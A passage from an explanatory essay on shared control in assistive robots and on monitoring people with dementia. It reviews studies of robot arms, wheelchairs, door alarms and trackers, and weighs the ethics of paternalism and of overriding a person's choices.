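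The user's path is better evidence of what he wants than the gripper's current distance from each object. Suppose the gripper started 50 centimetres from the cup and 80 from the bottle. It has now moved 40 centimetres and is 25 from the cup and 42 from the bottle. The cup is closer, but reaching it by this route would take 65 centimetres in total, 15 more than going straight there. Reaching the bottle would take 82, only 2 more than going straight there, so the bottle is the better guess.

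Dragan and Srinivasa tested both kinds of prediction on recordings of eight students who controlled a robot arm with their own body movements. Prediction from the path identified the right object for much more of each movement. It still made mistakes, partly because people didn't always take the shortest route. Some moved one joint at a time, which was easier for them but led to wrong predictions.

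The students had used two versions of the arm. The timid version gave more help as its confidence rose but never took over completely. The aggressive version took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each student tried both versions on easy and hard tasks. The machine was right about the object in half of the tasks and wrong at first in the other half.

The timid version was faster when the machine was wrong, and the aggressive version was faster on hard tasks when the machine was right. Overall, the aggressive version would save time only if the machine was wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases, which implies that a wrong takeover wasted about five times as much time as a right one saved. By the threshold rule, taking over is worthwhile only if the machine is at least 84 per cent sure. Eight students are too few to establish that figure for other people, and someone who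 tires quickly might accept more wrong takeovers to save effort.

Speed didn't fully explain the students' preferences. On easy tasks where the machine was right, some chose the timid version, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm's movements without realising that it had taken over. They were content, and the arm was doing what they wanted. But this means a machine can't treat a lack of resistance as proof that it has guessed correctly, because people who believe they are in control have no reason to resist.

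When the aggressive version headed for the wrong object, the students soon pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. This is a good safeguard for people who notice the mistake and can push back. The students also moved less precisely with the aggressive version, which made it harder for the machine to predict their goals from their movements.

### Helping before the goal is clear

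A machine that blends its command with the user's usually picks the most likely goal and helps with it. When several goals are about equally likely, its confidence is low, so it does little, even at the start of a movement, when the user may need help most.

The system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) assigns a probability to every goal and chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all of them. Suppose a man in a wheelchair is heading down a hall, and the system gives the bathroom a probability of 40 per cent, the bedroom 35 per cent and the kitchen 25 per cent. If it helped only when one room reached 60 per cent, it would do nothing. But if the bathroom and bedroom are both through the same narrow doorway, lining the chair up with that doorway has a 75 per cent chance of being useful, so the system can start to help without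 identifying which room he wants.

The model is a POMDP, like COACH's, in which the user's goal is hidden. Solving it exactly would take too long for a moving robot, so Javdani and colleagues approximate the solution. For each possible goal, the program calculates the cost of reaching it from the next position, assuming it will know the user's goal by then, and weights that cost by the goal's probability. As a result, it never moves just to find out what the user wants.

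This approach can also steer the machine around the pillar. The machine evaluates each movement by where it leads, so it can rule out a straight path into an obstacle if its designers penalize collisions heavily enough. Simple blending averages two commands without checking where the resulting movement leads.

In one user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input when the system helped early than when it used the usual method of predicting a goal and then blending the user's input with its own. But they were divided over which they liked better, and described a trade-off between speed and control. A machine that helps early moves before the user has shown what he wants, so he may experience good help as interference.

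Both methods need the user's goal to be on the machine's list. If a man wants to stop in the hall and look at a photograph, a wheelchair with only rooms on its list will keep steering him toward one. A designer can reduce this risk by returning full control to the user whenever his movements fit none of the listed goals well.

### Less effort, but no more satisfaction

People with disabilities often seem to value control more than measures of speed or effort would suggest. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm designed for a wheelchair, in weekly sessions over three weeks. One group steered the gripper manually, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. By the end, both groups took about the same time. The group using the automatic arm needed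 significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied.

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' earlier account of the trial, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, reports how people rated the device's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | Automatic arm | Manual arm |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
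| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Overall | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The overall difference is small, the groups were tiny, and the paper reports no test of whether chance could explain it. The group with automatic control even scored higher on self-esteem. The result is therefore weak evidence that people preferred manual control, but it counts against the assumption that saving people effort necessarily pleases them.

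Satisfaction in the automatic group was closely tied to the arm's performance and fell sharply among people who needed more clicks. In the manual group, people who needed more clicks were nearly as satisfied as the rest. Kim and colleagues conclude that people are less tolerant of a machine's poor performance than of their own. Although they made mistakes, the manual users also got faster over the three weeks.

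A person who can't do a task at all without help may see it differently. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people who had limited use of their arms, and showed videos of it to eight more. In its low-autonomy mode, the user chose how the fork should pick up a piece of fruit, when it should approach and at what angle. In the other modes, the robot took over one of these three choices. The researchers also deliberately caused the robot to make errors.

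The study found no significant difference between the modes. Having the robot make one choice didn't seem to reduce the user's effort either, perhaps because the user still had two others to make. But the six people with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on the questions about control and effort, and on average across all the questions about autonomy. One of the six disliked going step by step. He wanted to give one command and have the robot decide almost everything else, but he added, "what I do want to control is the speed". A single dial from manual to automatic would not have let him control the speed while leaving the other decisions to the robot.

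On average, the participants said they would accept errors in picking up food about 30 per cent of the time and in bringing it to the mouth about 25 per cent of the time. People may be less patient with a robot they use at every meal than they expect to be in a laboratory. The participants also didn't regard a five-second delay before the fork approached as an error, which suggests that a robot can often wait for a clearer sign.

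Even the low-autonomy mode automated most of the task. One participant, who already used a robot arm with no automatic features, said that eating one piece of fruit with it would take him about 45 minutes, while the average trial in the study took a minute and a half. So the participants were choosing between fairly similar amounts of help, and their indifference doesn't show that they would have been happy to do everything themselves.

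Task difficulty may help explain why these results differ, as Dragan and Srinivasa suggest for conflicting results in earlier studies. In their account, people are glad to hand over a task that is very hard for them if the machine does it well, but are divided over whether to hand over tasks they can manage. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concludes that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user.

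A newer version of the arm that Kim's team tested gives its user more choice. *End-to-End Intelligent Adaptive Grasping for Novel Objects Using an Assistive Robotic Manipulator* (2025) describes a sliding scale between manual and automatic control. The user picks a point on the scale and can take over at any time except when an object is slipping out of the gripper. In that case, the arm keeps control for a few seconds and tightens its grip, because the object would fall before the user could respond. In one test, the arm began to lift a full bottle of water, detected a slip within a second, and roughly doubled its grip force from 1.05 to 2.2 newtons.

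This exception is well chosen because it is short, it covers one event that sensors can detect directly, and almost everyone who picks up a bottle wants to keep hold of it. An exception for "unsafe behaviour" would have none of these advantages.

### Letting people tune the help

The user may be the best person to choose how much control to keep, even if they couldn't explain their choice. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them. They tried a setting, asked for a change and tried again, and all of them eventually reached a setting they were satisfied with.

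The method avoids a problem that troubled COACH's designers, who had to decide how many points to deduct for a prompt. Nobody has to put a number on the value of speed, effort or control. The user weighs them by trying the arm, and the researchers don't need to know how. Northwestern University's *Shared Control*, a description of the lab's work, says that people made adjustments by speaking, so they didn't need a free hand for a slider.

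All 17 settled on a setting, which shows that people can choose one, but not that they chose well. They might have stopped adjusting because they were tired, and a setting that suits an hour in a laboratory may not suit a month at home. Someone who chooses a lot of help on the first day may also never discover how much he could have learned to do. The system could occasionally invite him to try the next lower level of help so that he has the chance to find out.

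Tuning also requires the user to remember how the last setting felt and to judge whether the new one is better. Participants in Kim's trial had to score at least 22 out of 30 on the MMSE, and their average was 27.7. A user with moderate dementia might not remember the last setting, but could still show through behaviour that they disliked the current one.

### When ability changes from day to day

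The right level of control for a user may change from day to day, or within a day. People with dementia have good and bad days, and a person with a spinal cord injury may steer well in the morning and badly when tired. Anyone who might set the level has some advantage over the others.

| Who holds the setting | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what he wants and how the help feels | May not notice that he is having a bad day |
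| Carer | Sees him every day | May choose what spares her work or worry |
| Clinician | Can test him and knows similar patients | May see him for an hour, on a good day |
| System | Can adjust from minute to minute | Measures how he performs, not what he wants |

Letting the user set the level carries the most awkward risk, because the illness that makes him need more help can also stop him from seeing that he needs it. An invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose a man drives a powered wheelchair with two settings, low and high help, and 70 per cent of his days are good. On a good day, low help causes him no trouble, while high help causes 2 points of frustration. On a bad day, low help causes 6 points of harm from bumps and scrapes, while high help causes 1 point of trouble.

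| How the setting is chosen | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Always low help | 1.80 |
| Always high help | 1.70 |
| The user chooses, and recognises one bad day in three | 1.30 |
| A cautious carer chooses high help on every bad day and half the good ones | 1.00 |
| The system chooses, and is right on 80 per cent of days | 0.88 |

A clinician who visits twice a year can get results little better than those in one of the first two rows, whichever setting she picks. The user does better, even though he misses most of his bad days. The carer and the system do better still, but the figures include only frustration and collisions. If choosing for himself is worth more than 0.42 points a day to him, he should keep control of the setting and accept some extra collisions.

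A system that changes its own setting has another drawback. A driver learns how his wheelchair responds, and if it corrects his steering strongly one day and hardly at all the next, he can't rely on what he has learned. The system also needs good evidence of when to change. In a pilot study of 20 people, eight with spinal cord injuries, *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) found measures, computable during a task, that correlate with how difficult the user finds it. But some of them differed between injured and uninjured people and between types of control. A system trained on data from uninjured testers might therefore misclassify a disabled user as struggling when he was managing well in his own way. Comparing him with his own earlier performance would work better.

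The user, the clinician, the carer and the system can share control, and the limits that people placed on their Electric Elves suggest a way to divide it. The user decides what the system must never do and what it must always ask about. He might decide, for example, that the chair must never drive off without a command, or that the house must not talk to him in front of visitors. A clinician sets the chair's top speed after testing him. Within those limits, the system adjusts the help from minute to minute, and the carer can raise it for the day if she sees that he is unwell. Her change should lapse the next morning, because otherwise one bad day could restrict him for months.

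He can also decide on a good day what the chair should do on a bad one, though whether that choice should bind him later is a question for ethics and law. He should always be able to ask for more help without anyone's permission. The freedom to ask for less is harder to guarantee, because he may not have noticed how badly he is driving. If the worst likely result is a scraped door frame, the chair can reduce its help when he asks. If there are stairs, it could do so everywhere except near them.

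Limits from several people can conflict. Suppose a man forbids the system to phone his son without asking first, and the son forbids it to leave an alarm unanswered for more than ten minutes. If the man doesn't respond, every option breaks one of the rules. The Electric Elves program treated any situation in which the limits ruled out every action as forbidden too, and avoided any step that might lead to one. A home system can't avoid the situation, because the man may fall asleep at any time. Its installer should look for such conflicts while father and son are both present, and get them to agree on whose rule takes priority.

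## What should a system do when a person with dementia seems about to leave?

A woman with dementia walks to her front door at two in the morning. When the hall sensor fires, the system rates it equally likely that she is checking the lock or going out. If she goes out, she may stand on the step for a minute and come back, or she may get lost in the cold. Her daughter is asleep across town, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the system will do.

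### One word for many reasons

This behaviour is usually called wandering. *Ethical Considerations in Electronic Monitoring of the Cognitively Impaired* (Yang and Kels, 2017) defines it, quoting another source, as "seemingly aimless or disoriented ambulation". The word "seemingly" matters because a person can have an aim that observers cannot see.

The label "wandering" also makes research harder. In *Non-pharmacological interventions for wandering of people with dementia in the domestic setting*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Hermans, Htay and Cooley (2007) searched for randomised trials of drug-free ways to manage wandering at home and found none. They note that researchers have no agreed definition or theory of wandering, and that different people may do the same thing for different reasons. If a trial gave door alarms to a hundred "wanderers", the alarms might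 help some and distress others, and the average result could hide both effects.

Hughes (2008), in *Safer walking?*, writes that walking can benefit people with dementia physically and mentally, but that they also walk because they are anxious or confused. Howes, Denier and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care*, give habit and the wish to explore a new place as other reasons for walking, and say that a walk may mean something to the person even if carers can't tell what. They also list harms of frequent wandering, including weight loss, poor sleep, falls, an early move into a care home, and getting lost.

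The table gives some invented reasons why the woman might be at her door.

| Why she is there | What might help | What might make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| She worked early shifts for thirty years and thinks she is late | Telling her the time | A locked door, which leaves her late and trapped |
| She wants some air | Her coat, or company | Telling her to go back to bed |
| She is looking for her husband, who has died | Somebody to talk to about him | A recorded voice saying that it is night |
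| She is in pain | Finding out what hurts | Sending her back to the bed where it hurt |
| She wants to check the lock | Nothing | Almost any response |

A hall sensor may give the same reading for a former shift worker with dementia as for a woman with dementia who is looking for her husband. "It's two in the morning" may be just what the shift worker needs to hear, but it may make the woman more frightened, since her husband should have been home hours ago.

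A record of past nights can help narrow down why a woman with dementia gets up to leave. It might show, for example, that she gets up whenever her painkillers wear off. But it can't show whether she misses her husband or wants a walk. Someone who knows her might find out by asking.

### What the devices detect

A bed or chair sensor is usually a pad that registers when a person's weight leaves it. It detects that she has got up, which people do for many reasons. A door contact is a switch that changes when the door opens, whether she is going out or somebody is coming in. If there is also a movement sensor in the hall, a system can infer which from the order of events. Movement in the hall before the door opens suggests that she is leaving.

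The other common devices are ones the person wears or carries. Howes and colleagues describe watches, bracelets and fobs that find their position by satellite (GPS) or radio. A carer can look up where the wearer is, or draw a safe zone on a map and get an alert when the wearer crosses its edge. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, so a care home may instead use radio tags that receivers in the building detect.

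An earlier alert gives more time to respond but is more likely to be false. Suppose the woman gets up three times a night and leaves the building once a month. A bed sensor that alerts her daughter every time will wake the daughter about 90 times a month, and only one of those alerts will come before a departure. A door contact might alert the daughter five times, because her mother sometimes opens the door and looks out. If the system waits five minutes to see whether the mother comes back, it may send only one or two alerts.

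The delay can also make her harder to find. At a slow walking pace of one metre a second, she could be 300 metres away after five minutes, and 1,200 metres away by the time a responder arrives fifteen minutes later. The area she could be in grows with the square of the distance, from about 0.3 square kilometres to 4.5. Streets limit where she can go, but the responder still has to search a much larger area. A locator makes that search unnecessary if she is wearing it, but at two in the morning it may be on her bedside table.

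### Informing, persuading and preventing

When a person with dementia seems about to leave, some devices alert someone else, some try to persuade her to stay, and some prevent her from leaving.

| Effect | Device | What happens to the woman | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Bed or chair sensor | Her daughter learns that she is up | She was only going to the toilet |
| Informs | Door contact with a delay | A night team learns that she hasn't come back | She has a five-minute start |
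| Informs | Boundary alert | Her daughter's phone rings when she crosses a line on a map | The line cuts across her usual walk |
| Informs | Locator | Her daughter can see where she is | The battery is flat or she isn't wearing it |
| Persuades | Recorded message at the door | A voice tells her the time or suggests going back to bed | The message doesn't fit her reason for going |
| Persuades or prevents | Disguised door | She sees a bookcase or a curtain and turns back | She knows there was a door and searches for it |
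| Prevents | Hidden bolt or lock | She can't get out | She panics, or there is a fire |

How an alert affects a woman with dementia depends on who responds to it, even though an alert seems the mildest option. Her daughter might phone for a chat, or a tired care assistant might make her go back to bed. If the care assistant always does that, the door sensor works much like a lock. A designer who calls the sensor "monitoring only" leaves out what people do when they receive its alerts.

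A disguised door, such as one painted to look like a bookcase, is hard to classify. It may seem gentler than a bolt because it doesn't physically stop a woman with dementia from leaving. But it works only if she doesn't realise that it is a door, whereas a voice that tells her the time gives her a reason she can reject. Yang and Kels consider deception usually inappropriate when carers introduce tracking, and the same objection applies here. If the disguise fails, she may also be more distressed than if she had found the door locked.

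### Bed alarms in hospitals

The best-tested of these devices are the bed and chair alarms that hospitals use to prevent falls. In *Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls*, Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 16 units of an American city hospital either to continue as usual or to receive training and technical support in using bed alarms. The trial lasted 18 months and covered 27,672 patients. The trained units used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with fewer than 2 in the other units. But the extra alarms had no significant effect on falls or on how often staff physically restrained patients.

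This result is less decisive than it seems, because even the trained units used alarms on only about 6 per cent of patient-days. If those patients fell three times as often as the average patient, they would account for about 19 per cent of falls. Alarms that prevented half of those falls would reduce a unit's total by about 10 per cent, and the trial could easily have missed a reduction of that size.

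*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse, reducing alarm use, in 18 Melbourne hospital wards that used many alarms. In random order, the wards either cut down on alarms or stopped using them. Managers and clinicians from the hospitals had voted that alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days. The wards had about 10 falls per 1,000 bed-days at the start.

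| Change | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed-days | Upper limit of the estimate (95 per cent, one-sided) | Within the agreed margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 | Only just |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 | Uncertain |

A margin of 2 is generous when the starting rate is 10, and a stricter margin would have reversed the first conclusion. Many wards also didn't keep to their assigned level. Wards meant to stop using alarms had done so in 29 of 45 monthly records. Patients on these wards said alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they didn't rate their sleep as better overall.

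Other trials have had similar but inconclusive results. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the plan for the Melbourne trial, cites a Cochrane estimate from two trials that patients with alarms were 0.93 times as likely to fall as those without. The margin of error ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms might prevent most falls or more than double them. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023) say in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* that no randomised trial of alarms on their own has found a significant effect on falls. Hospitals still use them freely, and according to GeriPal, a blog on the care of older people, staff generally don't ask older patients' permission.

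These alarms may do so little because staff arrive too late. Pu and colleagues cite observations that 52 per cent of alarms were false and that a nurse who wasn't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. A patient can fall within seconds of standing up. The woman who has left her flat may have walked 65 metres in 65 seconds, but somebody nearby can still catch up with her. The hospital trials are weak evidence against door alarms because the harm those alarms warn of happens more slowly. The trials are better evidence that staff can adopt an alarm enthusiastically without making anyone safer.

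### Trials in people's homes

Studies in people's homes have tested mixed sets of equipment, and very little of their evidence is about leaving. Brims and Oliver (2019), in *Effectiveness of assistive technology in improving the safety of people with dementia*, found three randomised trials with 245 participants. Two recorded moves into care homes. People with the technology were 0.85 times as likely to move as those without, but the margin of error ran from 0.37 to 1.97, and the trials, which lasted a year or less, may have been too short to show a difference.

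The results for falls look better. People with the technology were half as likely to fall at home, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.78 times as likely. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one trial, in which 49 people had an electronic bracelet and a path of lights for the night. Over a year, 33 per cent of them fell at home, compared with 64 per cent of the 47 people without the equipment. But the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the bracelet, and none of the three trials tested location tracking.

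A larger trial, ATTILA, assigned 495 people with dementia in England to one of two levels of equipment. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* reports that a professional assessed everyone's needs. One group then got the devices and response services that the assessment indicated, while the other could have only basic items such as a pendant alarm, a key safe and an unmonitored smoke alarm. The fully equipped group moved into care at 0.84 times the rate of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After two years, they had accumulated fewer quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with how people rate their own health. So a full package doesn't seem to keep people at home for longer, though less useful devices in the package could have masked the benefit of a door alarm.

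The equipment may not have gone to the people who needed it most. Curnow, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home*, examined the records of 451 participants in ATTILA. Professionals had rated 73 per cent of them at low risk from wandering and 7 per cent at high risk. The choice of devices depended more on whether a person lived alone and how much support the carer gave than on the person's level of risk or cognitive impairment. Locators and movement alerts went most often to people who lived with somebody.

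A practical reason for this is that an alert is useless if nobody can answer it. As a result, the woman at the door, who lives alone, is less likely to get one than a woman whose husband might hear her leave anyway. For people who live alone, a council may do more good by paying for a night team than by buying more sensors.

Even an accurate tracker has to suit its wearer. Brims and Oliver describe a 2005 study of a GPS mobile phone that located people correctly, but 5 of the 11 participants dropped out because it was uncomfortable or hard to use. Devices have since become smaller, and more recent complaints have less to do with size. Some older people avoid monitoring because they fear they will end up in a care home sooner if their carers hear about every accident.

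### "Half of those missing for 24 hours"

Arguments for tracking often include an alarming figure. Yang and Kels state that more than half of wanderers missing for over 24 hours die or suffer serious injury. Their source is *Lost and … found*, a June 2012 report from the Alzheimer's Foundation of America, which they also cite for the claims that about 60 per cent of people with dementia wander and that an average police search takes nine hours and costs $1,500 an hour.

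According to its subtitle, the report reviews methods and technologies that help the police find missing adults, so the figure for deaths and injuries probably comes from earlier records. Yang and Kels don't say how many cases it covers, where they happened or what counted as a serious injury. The figure may be roughly right for the searches it is based on, but nobody should apply it to another country or climate without knowing what those searches were.

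Even if the figure is accurate, it describes only the worst cases. Suppose 1,000 people get lost and 970 turn up within a day. If 16 of the other 30 die or are seriously injured, the claim is true, but those 16 are only 1.6 per cent of everyone who got lost. The share is smaller still among people who go out at night and come straight back. A relative who applies "half" to the woman on her doorstep will greatly overestimate her danger.

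The figure also doesn't show how much harm faster searches would prevent. An injury can be the reason a person stays missing for so long, since somebody who has fallen into a ditch can't ask for directions or attract a passer-by's attention. If 10 of the 16 came to harm in the first hour, a locator that brought help after two hours could not have prevented those 10 accidents, although it might have saved some of the injured. A door alert that brought somebody within twenty minutes might have prevented several. The usual argument for a tracker may therefore support a quick response at the door more strongly.

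### The argument over tagging

Hughes and Louw took up the question in *Electronic tagging of people with dementia who wander* (BMJ, 2002). (This is a different Hughes from the one who wrote *Safer walking?*) The word "tagging" suggests an objection, which is that the practice treats people with dementia like offenders or cattle. Later writers often use milder names, such as "locator device" or "safer walking technology", but these don't answer the objection.

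Supporters of tracking argue that it can give people more freedom. If a man who walks to the newsagent every morning gets lost one day on the way home, his wife may stop him going out alone. If he wears a locator, she can let him go and look up where he is when he is late. Yang and Kels argue that remote monitoring can replace constant supervision or physical restraint. They cite a Swedish study in which 16 of 17 older people thought that electronic monitoring helped them to live independently. These people lived alone and already had alarms because of their health, but they were well enough to be interviewed, so people with moderate dementia may not share their views.

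Opponents doubt that people with dementia will get the extra freedom. Howes and colleagues point out that a carer may not let the person out more often because they have a locator. The carer then gets peace of mind, while the wearer puts up with the device and the loss of privacy. The hospital trial by Shorr and colleagues gives this worry some support, since staff who used many more alarms didn't restrain patients any less. Working on a busy ward is different from caring for a husband at home, but the nurses too could have used the alarms as a reason to relax other restrictions.

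Companies also market trackers mainly to carers. Howes, Denier and Gastmans (2022), in *Electronic Tracking Devices for People With Dementia*, studied the websites of 29 developers and found that they addressed mainly carers and left out people with dementia as an audience. Carers usually pay for the device and answer its alerts, so companies have good reason to talk to them. But a company that hears only from carers will learn more about their worries than about what it is like to wear the device. Research can also leave out people with dementia. Howes and colleagues asked 17 people, including relatives, clinicians and developers, to comment on their 2026 ethical framework, but for practical reasons they didn't directly consult anyone with dementia.

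Another objection is that tracking may replace company. A daughter who used to visit every evening may check her mother's location on her phone instead. Tracking could also improve the visits, if she no longer spends them asking her mother where she has been. Which of these happens probably depends on why she was visiting.

Trackers can also create a false sense of security. Suppose a husband wakes on 80 per cent of the nights when his wife goes out. He buys a tracker that works only if she is wearing it, which is true 70 per cent of the time, and if the battery is charged, it has a signal and he hears the alert, each of which is true 90 per cent of the time. The tracker therefore works about 51 per cent of the time. If he sleeps as lightly as before, he will now learn of 90 per cent of her departures. But if he relaxes and wakes only 40 per cent of the time, he will learn of only 71 per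 cent, fewer than before he bought it. To be no worse off, he must still wake without the alert on at least 59 per cent of those nights.

He may reasonably accept some of that loss, because he can't go on caring for his wife if he never sleeps properly. But a company that promises "peace of mind" encourages him to relax in a way that could make her less safe.

### What each side would need to show

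Supporters of tracking would need to show that people with trackers go out more, or spend less time behind locked doors, than similar people without them. Reports that carers worry less would not be enough. Opponents would need to show that people with trackers get fewer visits, or go out less because they know somebody is watching.

A single trial could test most of this. Researchers could give everyone the same locator but let only half of the carers see the wearer's position. For the other half, the device would record journeys, but the researchers would tell the carer the wearer's position only if the wearer went missing. They could then compare how often wearers in each group went out alone, how far they went and how many visitors they had. The trial would show whether carers allow a person more freedom when they can see where that person is. It wouldn't show how much faster a tracker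 makes a search, because both groups would have one in an emergency. Wearers would have to know that the device was recording them, which might change where they went.

Showing that trackers save lives would be much harder. If 2 per cent of people came to serious harm each year from getting lost, and trackers halved that rate, a year-long trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. ATTILA had 495 participants in total. In the meantime, search records could help if they showed whether the missing person had a tracker, whether it was working and how long the person had been gone before anyone noticed.

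### At two in the morning

Without such evidence, a designer can still choose responses that do little harm if the system misjudges what the woman intends. When she gets out of bed, the system can light the hall, which helps her wherever she is going. It shouldn't speak to her just because she is near the door, unless her family has tried the message and found that it calms her.

If she opens the door, waiting a few minutes gives the system much better evidence than the hall sensor did. Suppose she opens it on 20 nights, needs help on one of them, and is back inside within five minutes on 18 of the other 19. When the door opens, the probability that she needs help is 5 per cent. If she is still out five minutes later, it is 50 per cent, because only one harmless night and the night she needs help remain. Waiting until then to send an alert also lets her step out to look at the weather without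 being questioned.

A five-minute wait is right only in certain conditions. On a mild night in a quiet street, the system could wait ten. If it is freezing and her coat is still on its hook, or if there is a fast road outside, the system should alert someone at once, even though this will cause more false alarms. Her family can agree on these settings with her during the day.

The alert should go to someone who can reach her and preferably knows her. It should report what the sensors detected, for example that the front door opened at 2:04, that she hasn't come back and that it is two degrees below zero. A message that she is "wandering" or "trying to escape" might make the responder more forceful. If she has a locator, it could share her position only after an alert goes out, so that her daughter can use it to search for her but not to follow her to the shops.

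Whoever finds her should ask where she was going. If she was in pain, she needs a doctor more than a better alarm. If she keeps setting off for the early shift, a clock that shows whether it is day or night may be enough. If she wanted a walk, somebody could go with her the next afternoon.

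## When may a system override what a person is trying to do?

Suppose someone finds the woman on her front step and asks where she is going. She says that she wants a walk, doesn't want company and isn't coming in. Her intention is now clear, but someone still has to decide whether to stop her. A locked door would have kept her inside before anyone could ask what she wanted.

A system overrides a person when it stops them from doing what they are trying to do, or does something they are resisting. A hidden door bolt is an override, and so is a pill dispenser that stays locked when the person wants a tablet. A spoken reminder isn't an override, because the person can ignore it.

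### Mill's bridge

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, against their will, for their own good. Locking a man in so that he can't catch cold is paternalism, but locking him in so that he can't rob his neighbour isn't, because it protects the neighbour.

John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism towards adults, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he described a case in which he thought force would not violate a person's liberty. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the officer may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall in. If the bridge is only risky, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so the officer may warn him but not stop him. Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too absorbed to think.

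In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows others to stop a choice only if it isn't informed or voluntary, while hard paternalism allows them to stop it even if it is. Feinberg also allowed a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and he set a higher standard of voluntariness for choices that are more dangerous or harder to undo.

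A tablet dispenser that locks for twelve hours after each dose stops both a woman who has forgotten she took her first dose and a woman who remembers it but is in pain and wants another. The first woman is like the man at the bridge, since she wants her medicine but doesn't want an overdose. The second is making a choice, perhaps a bad one. The lock is easier to defend if the second woman can call a pharmacist who can release another dose.

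Feinberg's sliding standard is sensible, but people can misuse it. A daughter who thinks nobody in her right mind would go out in a frost can require her mother to show more and more understanding until she fails the test, and the daughter is then practising hard paternalism while calling it soft.

### What a sensor can't show

Soft paternalism depends on whether the person understands what she is doing, but sensors detect only her behavior. At 2 a.m., a woman who thinks it is daytime opens the door in much the same way as a woman who knows the time and wants some air.

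More sensors help a little. Suppose the woman goes out on 30 nights a year, and on 20 of them she knows the time and the weather. She takes her coat on 16 of those 20 nights. On the 10 nights when she is confused, she takes it on 5, out of habit. A door that locked whenever the coat was still on its hook would lock on 9 nights, including 4 when she knew what she was doing, and would let her out on 5 nights when she was confused.

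A system that looks for unusual behaviour is also flawed because its designers have treated odd choices as evidence of confusion. Confusion does explain some of these choices, but people without dementia go out at odd hours too. This design leaves a person with dementia no way to do something odd on purpose.

Feinberg's brief intervention looks more promising, since a door could stay shut for a short time while somebody checks whether she understands the danger. But only the prospect of finding out justifies the delay, and a recorded question can't establish this if her answers are unreliable. A soft paternalist can accept the lock if a neighbour who knows her arrives within a few minutes and talks to her. If nobody comes until breakfast, the lock has kept her in all night without anyone learning whether she understood. Her family would then have to justify it by what they already know about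 her, for instance that she is nearly always confused at that hour, and keep checking that this is still true.

### The dignity of risk

Even someone who doesn't fully understand a risk may lose something when other people remove it. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, argued this in a 1972 article, *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses a term now widely considered offensive). He had seen services in Scandinavia that exposed people to more of the ordinary risks of working and living among others. He wrote that overprotection looks kind but can smother people and take away their dignity. It can also keep them from growing the way everyone else does, by trying things and sometimes failing.

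The part of this argument about learning is weaker for a woman with dementia who won't remember tomorrow what went wrong today. But the argument is also about respect, which doesn't depend on her learning anything. Adults normally decide which small risks are worth taking, and a woman whose family removes every risk can tell that they have stopped treating her as an adult.

Critics fear that the phrase "dignity of risk" can excuse neglect. A care home without enough staff can leave residents to walk alone and call this dignity. Perske wanted staff to learn which risks were prudent, which is hard to do without paying attention to residents. One way to tell respect from neglect is to check whether the home first made walking safer, for example by mending broken paving, or left the hazard in place to save money. A company deserves the same suspicion if it removes alerts from its product to save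 on a response centre and advertises the change as giving users more freedom.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2009), in *Dementia: ethical issues*, recommended replacing risk assessments with "risk-benefit assessments", because a list of dangers leaves out what a person loses by avoiding them. In its example, keeping a man away from a cooker may seem safer, but the pleasure he takes in cooking may outweigh the danger.

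When someone can't decide whether to use a device, the Council wants carers to weigh several matters case by case, including the person's own views and concerns, the device's likely benefit, how far it affects carers' interests, and the danger of losing human contact. The Council doesn't say how much weight each matter deserves, so two careful families could reach opposite answers about the same tracker. The list is still useful because it openly includes the carer's interests. If a daughter says she wants the tracker so that she can sleep, that is a respectable reason, and her mother can respond to it. They can't discuss that trade-off if the daughter says the tracker is purely for her mother's good.

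### Earlier wishes and present ones

Respecting the woman's wishes is harder if they have changed. Before her illness she may have been cautious and hated to worry anyone, and now she may want to be outside every night.

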